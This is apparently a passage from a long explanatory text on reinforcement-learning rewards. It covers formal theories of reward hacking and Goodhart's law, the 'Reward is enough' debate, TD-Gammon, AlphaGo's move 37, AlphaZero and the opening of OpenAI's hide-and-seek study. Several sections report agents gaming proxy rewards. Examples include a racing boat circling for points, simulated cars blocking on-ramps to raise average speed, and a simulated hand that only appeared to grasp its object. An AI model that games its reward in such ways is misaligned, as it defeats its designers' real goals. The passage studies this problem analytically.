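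Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, only shaping of this form is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards of other forms and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. The theorem extends to games with several players, where such shaping leaves the Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised all the changes to a reward function that preserve optimal policies.

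Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it can't correct a flawed reward. In CoastRunners, adding a potential for progress along the course might have helped the agent learn faster, but the best policy would have been the same. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards that can change the optimal policy. The studies that reported faster learning with potentials mostly used grid worlds or other small systems.

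### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Shaping theory assumes that the designer already has the right reward function and wants to speed up learning. More often the designer has a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that could go wrong. Writing J for a policy's expected return, they call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

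J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is unhackable if no policy change that raises the expected proxy return lowers the expected true return.

In one example, a robot can clean some or all of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

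This proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy gets a proxy reward of 1 and the second gets 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy was safe when proxy rewards could differ only by whole rooms, but randomness allows arbitrarily small differences, which the true reward for cleaning the kitchen can outweigh.

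Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy reward either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same return. The agent can't learn anything from a proxy of the second kind.

The argument is easiest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies and stick with the result. Suppose one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Suppose also that a third policy has the same true return as a coin that picks the best policy 30% of the time and the worst otherwise, but the same proxy return as a coin that picks the best 50% of the time. A 40% coin then has a higher true return than the third policy but a lower proxy return, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages have to match for every policy, and then the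 two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that choose afresh at every step.

The theorem applies to any set of policies within which small adjustments are possible in every direction. It therefore still rules out a useful unhackable proxy when the comparison is limited to policies that score nearly as high as possible, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. For a finite list of policies, though, such a proxy always exists, as it did for the robot that either cleaned a room or didn't.

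Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever come near either of them. The researchers point out that a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward also counts, although an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. The theorem does, however, rule out making a proxy safe in general by leaving out a few details.

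*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) weakens the requirement by applying the same definition to only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that is best under a repaired proxy. It proves that the repaired proxy and the true reward are not hackable relative to this pair. The proxy may still misrank other policies, but it won't rate its own best policy above the reference if that policy is worse under the true reward.

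### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it describes cases where training on a proxy improves the true reward for a while and then makes it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains the turning point with geometry.

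A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These counts, called the policy's occupancy measure, are the coordinates of a point. The policy's expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in space, and the return measures how far a point lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and corners, and each corner belongs to a policy that never acts at random. Finding the best policy means finding the point in the solid that lies farthest in the reward's direction.

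The proxy and the true reward each point in a direction. If the angle between them is zero, they rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But the agent eventually hits a face of the solid and can't continue straight. It then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

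A two-dimensional example is enough to show this. A boat's policies differ only in progress along the course, from 0 to 1, and circling, from 0 to 3. The proxy reward gives one point for each unit of either. The designer also values progress at one point per unit but would deduct half a point for each unit of circling. Training starts at zero on both and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

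| Stage of training | Circling | Progress | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 |

At first, the boat circles more and also gets further along the course, and the progress adds more to the true reward than the circling takes away. Once the boat is completing the course, only more circling can raise the proxy reward, so the true reward falls even though neither reward function has changed.

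Karwowski and colleagues turned this picture into a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance on the map falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the boat example, the angle is about 72 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The first leg gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains 1, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward peaks at 0.5. If the designer had known that the angle was below 45 degrees, training would have continued along the second leg. That would have been correct, because any true reward that close to the proxy also rises along that leg.

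The rule is cautious, so some reward is lost. At the edge the boat earns 0.5, but it would earn 1 if it made full progress without circling. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it, but agents using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The 19.3% depends on which worlds and proxies they chose to sample, so it doesn't indicate how often real projects run into trouble. A designer would also need a value for θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than that value.

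### Judging a proxy by familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer usually pictures some typical behaviour, which they call the base policy, and picks a proxy reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. A proxy is correlated if its rewards have a positive correlation, r, with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

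In one simulation, a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers, and the designer wants to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a sensible proxy because traffic moves faster when commutes are short, as long as people drive normally. But the self-driving cars can raise average speed the most by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so normal driving could not have revealed the flaw.

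The racing boat fits this definition if the base policy is human play. Human players mostly head for the finish, so their points and progress probably go together, and the agent that circled did worse at racing than they did. Compared with a boat that steers at random and never finishes, however, the circling boat does no worse at racing, so its behavior isn't reward hacking under this definition.

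Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much true reward an agent gains when it trains on a correlated proxy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The term χ² measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is (1 − 1.8)/0.8 = −1, so the true reward may have fallen.

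They therefore subtract from the proxy a penalty that grows as the agent departs from familiar behaviour. In the traffic simulation, the base policy earned a true reward of about −2,280. Training on speed alone lowered this to about −57,400, while training with the penalty, at its best setting, raised it to about −1,150.

A penalty of this kind also discourages good surprises, because an excellent strategy that people rarely use is just as far from their usual behaviour as a harmful one. The theorem doesn't cover actions that the base policy never takes. However, the recommended penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), so it is zero when the proxy matches the true reward perfectly. In Go, the score for winning is what the designers want, so by this formula an agent needs no penalty for departing from human play. Average speed is only roughly what a traffic planner wants, so removing the penalty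 there is dangerous.

### Is a simple reward enough?

The theories so far mostly concern what can go wrong. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same observation, that a simple reward can produce behaviour nobody specified, but treats it as a possible route to general intelligence. Silver, Singh and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward.

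Silver and colleagues argue that in a rich enough environment, an agent must have many abilities to earn a great deal of reward, even when the reward is simple. A squirrel that only needs to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels. Memory and deception don't need separate rewards, because a squirrel without them goes hungry. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might have to understand language so that it could predict messes from conversation. Silver and colleagues then conjecture that agents could acquire such abilities by trial and error. Their main example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It developed openings, a sense of shape and a habit of playing safe when ahead, which earlier researchers had tried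 to build as separate parts.

Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters rather little for producing a wide range of abilities. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They offer this as a case for optimism, but it also looks a lot like specification gaming, since somebody who wanted a few pebbles for a garden path would not want a quarry. In a richer environment, a simple reward can produce more abilities, but the agent also has more ways to earn it that the designer would hate.

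One objection was that the hypothesis has too little content to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeats its claim instead of offering specific evidence. Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that the same abilities will emerge from many different rewards. That claim could turn out to be false, but a failed experiment wouldn't refute it, because they put no limit on how rich the environment must be or how long learning may take. The complaint about evidence is also fair, since, as they acknowledge, games are far simpler than the world of squirrels.

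*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against reducing everything to one number, because intelligence involves weighing several conflicting objectives. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) later summarised this argument. Silver and colleagues had already written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but a weighted sum can't represent every sensible preference. Suppose a robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two options scores at least 5, while the balanced option scores 4. Someone who wants some of each would still choose the balanced option. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would also favour it, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums but not of all scalar rewards.

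Skalse and colleagues found that some preferences over whole policies can't be expressed as a reward for each action in each state. In a world with two states and two actions, there are four policies that never act at random. These can be ranked in 24 ways, but only 12 of the rankings match any reward function. In principle, though, any desired behaviour can be made optimal by some reward, which is enough for a designer who cares only about the top of the ranking.

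A broader objection comes from *Reward is not enough* (2022), which describes reinforcement learning as useful in some applications but incomplete as a framework for natural or artificial intelligence. It argues that the complexities of intelligent behaviour are more than complications on top of reward maximisation. Silver and colleagues had already partly answered this objection, accepting that explaining language by reward goes back to behaviourism but pointing out that their agents can build and use internal states. The two sides seem to want different things from an explanation. For example, the fact that memory helps a squirrel eat explains why squirrels have memory, but explains very little about how it works.

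In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) repeat the argument that maximising a single reward very effectively may be enough to produce broad abilities. They add that if human experts judge an agent's actions before anyone sees the consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue. They therefore want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment itself, such as a learner's exam results or the measured strength of a new material.

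Exam results are a proxy for knowing Spanish, though, and heart rate is a proxy for fitness. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that such measures are almost certainly hackable. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should choose and combine the measures to suit the user's goal, and that the user's feedback should correct the combination over time, much as people set targets for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. If an agent began turning everything into paperclips, they argue, people would worry, and the reward could change before the agent got far. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their remedy also depends on people noticing the problem, and the evaluator who rewarded the simulated hand didn't notice that it only appeared to grasp its object.

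### The best strategy and the one training finds

Most of these results concern which policies are best or how two policies compare, but an agent also has to find the policy, which can be hard. In the invented race, suppose the boat has five actions at each step, begins by choosing at random, and needs ten particular choices in a row to complete a lap of the lagoon. The chance of a full lap on the first attempt is about one in ten million. If each target is worth a point and the first is three moves away, the chance of hitting that one is 1 in 125, and the agent can learn the lap target by target. If a completed lap instead earned three points and single targets in the lagoon earned nothing, circling would still earn 60 and remain the best strategy, but the agent would probably never discover it.

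The theory of shaping also doesn't predict how an agent behaves before it reaches the best policy. Potential-based rewards don't change the best policy, but designers add them to change what the agent tries while learning. Two agents with the same best policy can therefore behave quite differently if training stops before either reaches it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

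In their experiments, Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, a method that calculates good policies from a complete description of the world, so their agents didn't have to discover strategies by exploring. This tests the geometry cleanly, but a real agent exploring a large environment may stop well short of the boundary or reach a different part of it.

An agent that hasn't found the best policy may also find a much better one later. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a simulated cheetah, a standard test for learning algorithms. With better optimisation, it learned to cartwheel and far exceeded all earlier scores, breaking the simulator. They chose a strict definition partly because a designer can't assume that an agent will reach the best policy or that it won't. Experiments described later test for such jumps directly by varying the agent's capability. Skalse and colleagues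 were also concerned about simple behaviours that earn a high true reward but score poorly on the proxy. An agent may pass through these early in training, and a designer who watches it improve could come to trust the proxy shortly before the true reward starts to fall.

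## Unexpected moves in backgammon, Go and chess

In backgammon, Go and chess, a designer can reward winning directly, so a surprising move that helps to win is rarely specification gaming. The tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents comes close. People argue more about whether a surprising move was good and how the program came to play it. Most of the evidence is game records and strong players' opinions of them, and some of those opinions have later been reversed.

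### Backgammon openings

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker hits it and sends it back to the start, but two checkers on the same point are safe. The winner usually scores one point, or two for a gammon, which is a win before the loser has taken any checkers off the board.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It works much like the tic-tac-toe player in Sutton and Barto's textbook, but it uses a neural network instead of a table because backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions. The network began with random settings, and its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for human players. After a few thousand games, it was hitting its opponent's checkers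 and protecting its own.

After 200,000 games, a version of TD-Gammon given only the checkers' positions was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, which describe what experts consider important in a position, and the new version easily surpassed Neurogammon. The version that surprised experts therefore had some human knowledge of what to look for, but nobody had told it which moves to prefer.

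TD-Gammon always played the move it rated highest, so its exploration came from the dice. Tesauro points out that in a game without dice, a program training against itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well only because its opponent plays the same way. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go.

TD-Gammon's best-known discovery concerns the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to slot, which means moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point and leaving it alone there in the hope of adding a second checker next turn. After a roll of 2-1, the opponent hits that checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. If it isn't hit, 28 of the player's 36 rolls bring a second checker to the point, so slotting succeeds about 45% of the time. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to split its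 two rearmost checkers, moving one of them from the 24 point to the 23 point.

In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis of the two plays, slotting and splitting. The analysis used a rollout, in which a program plays out each position thousands of times with random dice and compares the average results. A few top players tried splitting and won tournaments, and others followed. According to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments by 1995.

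Later, stronger programs only partly confirmed this. *Backgammon Openings* (Keith, 2006) compared the plays using GNU Backgammon rollouts. The figures are average points per game.

| Opening roll | Splitting | Slotting | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0045 | +0.0088 | Slotting, by 0.0043 |
| 4-1 | +0.0024 | −0.0063 | Splitting, by 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | +0.0056 | −0.0031 | Splitting, by 0.0087 |

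With a 2-1, the old play of slotting ranked best again, and Keith reports that most experts had returned to it. The differences are so small that someone who chose the worse play for 2-1 in a hundred games would expect to lose less than half a point in total. Keith also suggests that slotting with a 4-1 may eventually prove better as programs improve. Not everyone had given up slotting. In a sample of online games from 1994 to 2004, played mostly by advanced players and experts, players slotted with 36% of their 2-1s, 20% of their 4-1s and 24% of their 5-1s.

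The choice can also depend on the scoring rule. In Keith's rollout for 4-1, slotting wins slightly more games than splitting (50.00% against 49.84%) but also loses more gammons (14.5% of games against 13.5%). Slotting would be better if all wins counted the same, but these figures favour splitting under the score TD-Gammon trained on, which counted gammons double.

In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved of. TD-Gammon later recommended using two of the four moves on the rear checkers instead. Its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point, about twenty times the difference between the two plays for 2-1. Tesauro writes that most experts accepted this result because they considered TD-Gammon's rollouts the most reliable analysis available.

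This evidence is somewhat circular, since the program that recommended the move was also used to evaluate it. An error in the network could affect both the recommendation and the play in the rollout. Averaging over thousands of games removes much of the luck but not such an error. Tesauro replies that rollouts had proved reliable in most normal positions even when the program was only of intermediate strength.

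TD-Gammon changed expert play before it could beat the experts. Its first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, the second lost 7 over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and judged that it handled complicated positions better than people did but made technical errors in simpler ones.

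### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, which has no dice, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind trained it in stages, the first of which did not reward winning.

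In that stage, DeepMind trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network assigned a probability to every legal move in a position, and its top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy that matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move.

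A copy of the policy network was then trained by reinforcement learning. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received a reward only for the result of each game. The random choice of opponent prevented it from learning to beat only its latest version. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitated people.

DeepMind then trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When it learned from complete human games, it memorised their results, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games. The team therefore had the self-play network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each, which almost eliminated the gap.

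During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. The search consists of many simulations. At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo picks the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have included the move, N(a) is the number of those simulations, and P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move. The bonus u is therefore larger for likely moves at first and shrinks as the search visits them. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and also plays the game out quickly with the crude policy. It uses the combined result to update the averages for the moves that led there. When its time is up, it plays the move it has visited most often.

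The probabilities P came from the network that imitated people, so AlphaGo began its search with moves a person would be likely to consider. It played better this way than with probabilities from the stronger network, which had trained by self-play. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

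Suppose, for example, that all moves have the same average result, so that only the bonus matters. A move with a probability of 50% needs about 5,000 visits before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Counting visits to every move on the board, the search runs about 10,000 simulations before it tries the unlikely move once. If the first results are good, the search keeps returning to it, and the low starting probability matters less and less. Pachi, an older Go program that DeepMind used for comparison, ran 100,000 simulations per move, so 10,000 is feasible.

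### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the right side of the board. This technique, called a shoulder hit, is common, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, which is farther in than usual. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and Lee took about 15 minutes to reply.

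Shortly after the match, Google published a post in which the DeepMind team said that, according to its data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating on the match, had already given American Go E-Journal the figure the day after the game, saying that one of the programmers had found it in the program's files. As Redmond understood it, the move had been at the edge of AlphaGo's search, which then made it the first choice, but he admitted that he didn't really understand the mechanics.

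Both accounts fit the published design if the figure is the policy network's probability P, which it almost certainly is. In that case, the figure was a prediction of how people would play, made by a network trained on online games. It was not AlphaGo's estimate of how good the move was, and it did not come from a survey of professionals. DeepMind reported how often the network's top choice was right, but that rate is a poor guide to its accuracy for very rare moves.

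The 1 in 10,000 probability given to move 37 is also less impressive than it sounds. If a position has 200 moves with that probability each, a person will play one of them about once every 50 turns. A low probability shows only that a move is unusual. Most such moves are terrible, and AlphaGo still had to pick out a good one. Three days after move 37, Lee found a move that Google gave the same odds, move 78 in game four, and it led to AlphaGo's only loss.

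It is less clear that move 37 won the game. Demis Hassabis calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place, but he co-founded and runs DeepMind, so he is not a neutral judge. The day after the game, Redmond thought that Lee had had a pretty good chance of winning until the middle game. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the loss on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time; he is quoted in DeepMind's own match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also argues that, in analytical terms, the move did not win the game, citing expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards.

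According to American Go E-Journal, Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midway point, when the commentators could not tell who was ahead. AlphaGo may well have been right, since it won, but its confidence at that stage doesn't show that move 37 in particular was responsible. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, lists other unconventional moves in the same opening, including moves 13 and 15, and argues that move 37, a shoulder hit, helped to make them work. The win may therefore have come from the combination of these moves rather than from move 37 alone.

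A startling move can also affect the opponent. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* calls move 37 a blow to Lee in human terms and compares it with Garry Kasparov's match against the chess computer Deep Blue, in which Kasparov played well below his usual form. Lee spent 15 minutes of his two-hour allowance thinking about the move, and he made his later mistakes under the one-minute limit that applied after the allowance ran out. If the shock or the lost time contributed to his defeat, the move helped partly because it was unexpected, whether or not it was the best move on the board.

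AlphaGo also played surprising moves that commentators thought were bad. The match log records a mistake at move 79 of game four, and Redmond thought move 48 of game five looked like a similar error. AlphaGo still won game five, and according to the log, an early move in that game that looked wrong might have been creative. These moves get much less attention than move 37. To measure how often AlphaGo's surprising moves were good, one would have to count all of them, including those that weakened its position.

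### Creativity or search

Fan Hui, who later helped DeepMind analyse AlphaGo's games, called move 37 "a moment of inspiration" in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* (2019). In the same exhibition, Hassabis offers a more useful test. He says a creative move must be effective as well as original, because anyone can produce an original move in Go by playing at random. By this test, move 37's creativity depends mostly on whether it was a good move, and a later analysis gives some evidence that it was. In 2019, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* analysed the game with KataGo, a strong open-source program, which would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves.

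The move can be described as a result of search, since the policy network had almost ruled it out and AlphaGo chose it only after calculating. But search also depends on a way to distinguish good results from bad ones. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post based on DeepMind's paper, argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, which had learned from self-play. The crude policy that finished each simulated game had learned from human moves, so it was unlikely to reveal the merits of a move that humans would be unlikely to play. This explanation is plausible, though the simulated games might still have favoured the move for other reasons.

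AlphaGo also relied less on brute force than Deep Blue. Silver, Huang and colleagues write that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo needed search to overcome its human-trained first guess, but later networks can suggest the move without any search. Recent KataGo networks give it a probability of about 25% before they look ahead.

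The two descriptions are therefore compatible. AlphaGo found the move through search and continued to favour it because of an evaluation learned from self-play. This counts as creativity under Hassabis's definition, though it may not under others. Hassabis has since set a higher standard for "true original invention", which would require inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

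AlphaGo's published design started from millions of human moves and used them to decide where to search first. Self-play let the program depart from human habits, though they remained part of its design. The exhibition therefore overstates AlphaGo's independence when Fan tells visitors that its decisions are free of the tradition and teaching of human play. Fan had made a similar claim when DeepMind published professional commentaries on the match. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) quotes Fan as calling the program "unconstrained by human biases".

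### Would a retrained AlphaGo play it again?

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* concludes that the move wasn't inevitable, either for a retrained AlphaGo or for the original program facing the same position again. If DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo from the beginning, chance would affect the order of the training positions, the choice of opponents and the moves in self-play. The second program might never encounter positions that reveal the value of a shoulder hit like Move 37. The original program would have identical networks if it faced the position again, but chance would still affect its simulated games. The post bases its conclusion on AlphaGo's published design, without running any program.

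KataGo, which a different team trained separately, also chose the same point. This is a small piece of evidence that the move doesn't depend entirely on one lucky training run. But KataGo evaluated a position that AlphaGo had already helped to create. A retrained AlphaGo might have played differently at move 13 or 15, and then the position would never have arisen.

A proper test would be to train several copies of AlphaGo, give each of them the position after move 36 many times, and count how often they choose the shoulder hit. Repeating this with parts of the program removed would show which parts the move depends on. DeepMind ran similar comparisons for overall strength, and an AlphaGo that combined the value network with quick simulated games won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. That is good evidence about why AlphaGo was strong, but it doesn't explain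 any particular move.

A game record contains only the moves, but Silver, Huang and colleagues published more for one position from an informal game against Fan: the value network's estimates, the results of the quick games, the human-trained probabilities and the share of simulations that each move received. Fan did not play the reply AlphaGo had predicted, but he later said he preferred the predicted move. The same breakdown for move 37 would show whether the move had scored well in the value network's estimates or in the quick games, but not which experiences in training had produced the estimates.

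### Programs that learned without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random play and learned without human games. It trained a single network to predict the winner and the moves its own search selected. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. They also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

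Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero independently rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people have worked out over centuries, and later came to prefer new variations. It learned about ladders, long zigzag chases in which one player captures the other's stones, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Chess players were at least as interested in its style as in its results. In their book *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe how AlphaZero often pushed a rook's pawn, one of the two at the edges of the board, far up towards the enemy king. A white pawn on h6 stops the black king from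 escaping to g7 and can remain a nuisance for the rest of the game. AlphaZero also gave up pawns or pieces for more active positions, often without any immediate way to win them back.

Conventional chess programs, unlike AlphaZero, used hand-written rules that gave points for things like extra pieces, and strong players had tuned such rules for decades. The games against Stockfish can't show whether leaving out this human knowledge led to AlphaZero's new style, including the pawn advance, because AlphaZero also had a different kind of search, a neural network and far more training than anyone could give a person.

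AlphaZero's style is also hard to measure from selected games. Human players attacked with rook's pawns long before AlphaZero. Showing that it did so unusually often would require counting these advances in similar positions played by AlphaZero, Stockfish and strong human players, not only in the games that made good examples for a book. Later researchers studied its style more directly by extracting concepts from AlphaZero's network and by training teams of AlphaZero players to differ from one another.

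### What human players did next

Professionals quickly started copying the programs. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, opened a game against AlphaGo by placing a stone on the 3-3 point, near the corner. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, note that people rarely played there but AlphaGo often did. A single opening is weak evidence of copying, and Ke may have been trying to unsettle the program.

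Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the change on a much larger scale in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To measure the quality of each move, they had a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better decision. For example, if the player's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the program's gave 55%, the difference was three percentage points. The calculation involved 58 billion simulated game patterns. The researchers counted a move as novel if it had not appeared earlier in the records.

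Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made novel moves more often, and these moves became associated with higher decision quality. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones, which may have improved their decisions.

Given the timing, the programs probably had something to do with professional Go players' improvement. But every professional heard about AlphaGo at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of players who didn't know about it. Within a couple of years, players could also run strong programs at home and check every move of their games. This fast feedback might have improved their play even if the programs had never played anything surprising. In that case, the novelty in the players' moves would be a side effect of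 better training rather than the reason they improved.

Using programs to measure the quality of play causes another difficulty, because a professional who memorises one program's opening will score well when judged by a similar program, whether or not the player understands the moves. Such scores can also change. In backgammon, a player who gave up slotting with a 2-1 in 1995 was following the best program of the time, but that choice was a very small mistake according to Keith's rollouts. Go programs also have weaknesses, and researchers have built opponents that exploit them.

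Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the public release of a strong Go program. After the release, players chose the program's recommended moves more often and made fewer and smaller errors. The improvement was greatest early in the game, where players can most easily prepare at home, and younger players gained more than older ones. Memorising openings would produce much the same pattern. A better test of understanding would be how players handle positions they couldn't have prepared, especially when the program recommends a move they have never seen.

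## Experiments with agents that compete

Self-play gave the Go and backgammon programs an opponent that improved as they did. Researchers can study this process more closely in games they design themselves, because they can change the rules, retrain the agents and record when each strategy appears. The best-known example is a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI published in 2019.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

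In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. Each agent sees only what is in front of it and not blocked from view.

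A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. At each later step, the hiders receive +1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 if a seeker can see at least one. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, receives −10. Ignoring discounting, hiders who stay out of sight for all 144 steps after the preparation phase earn 144. If the seekers find them halfway through those steps and keep them in view, the hiders earn zero.

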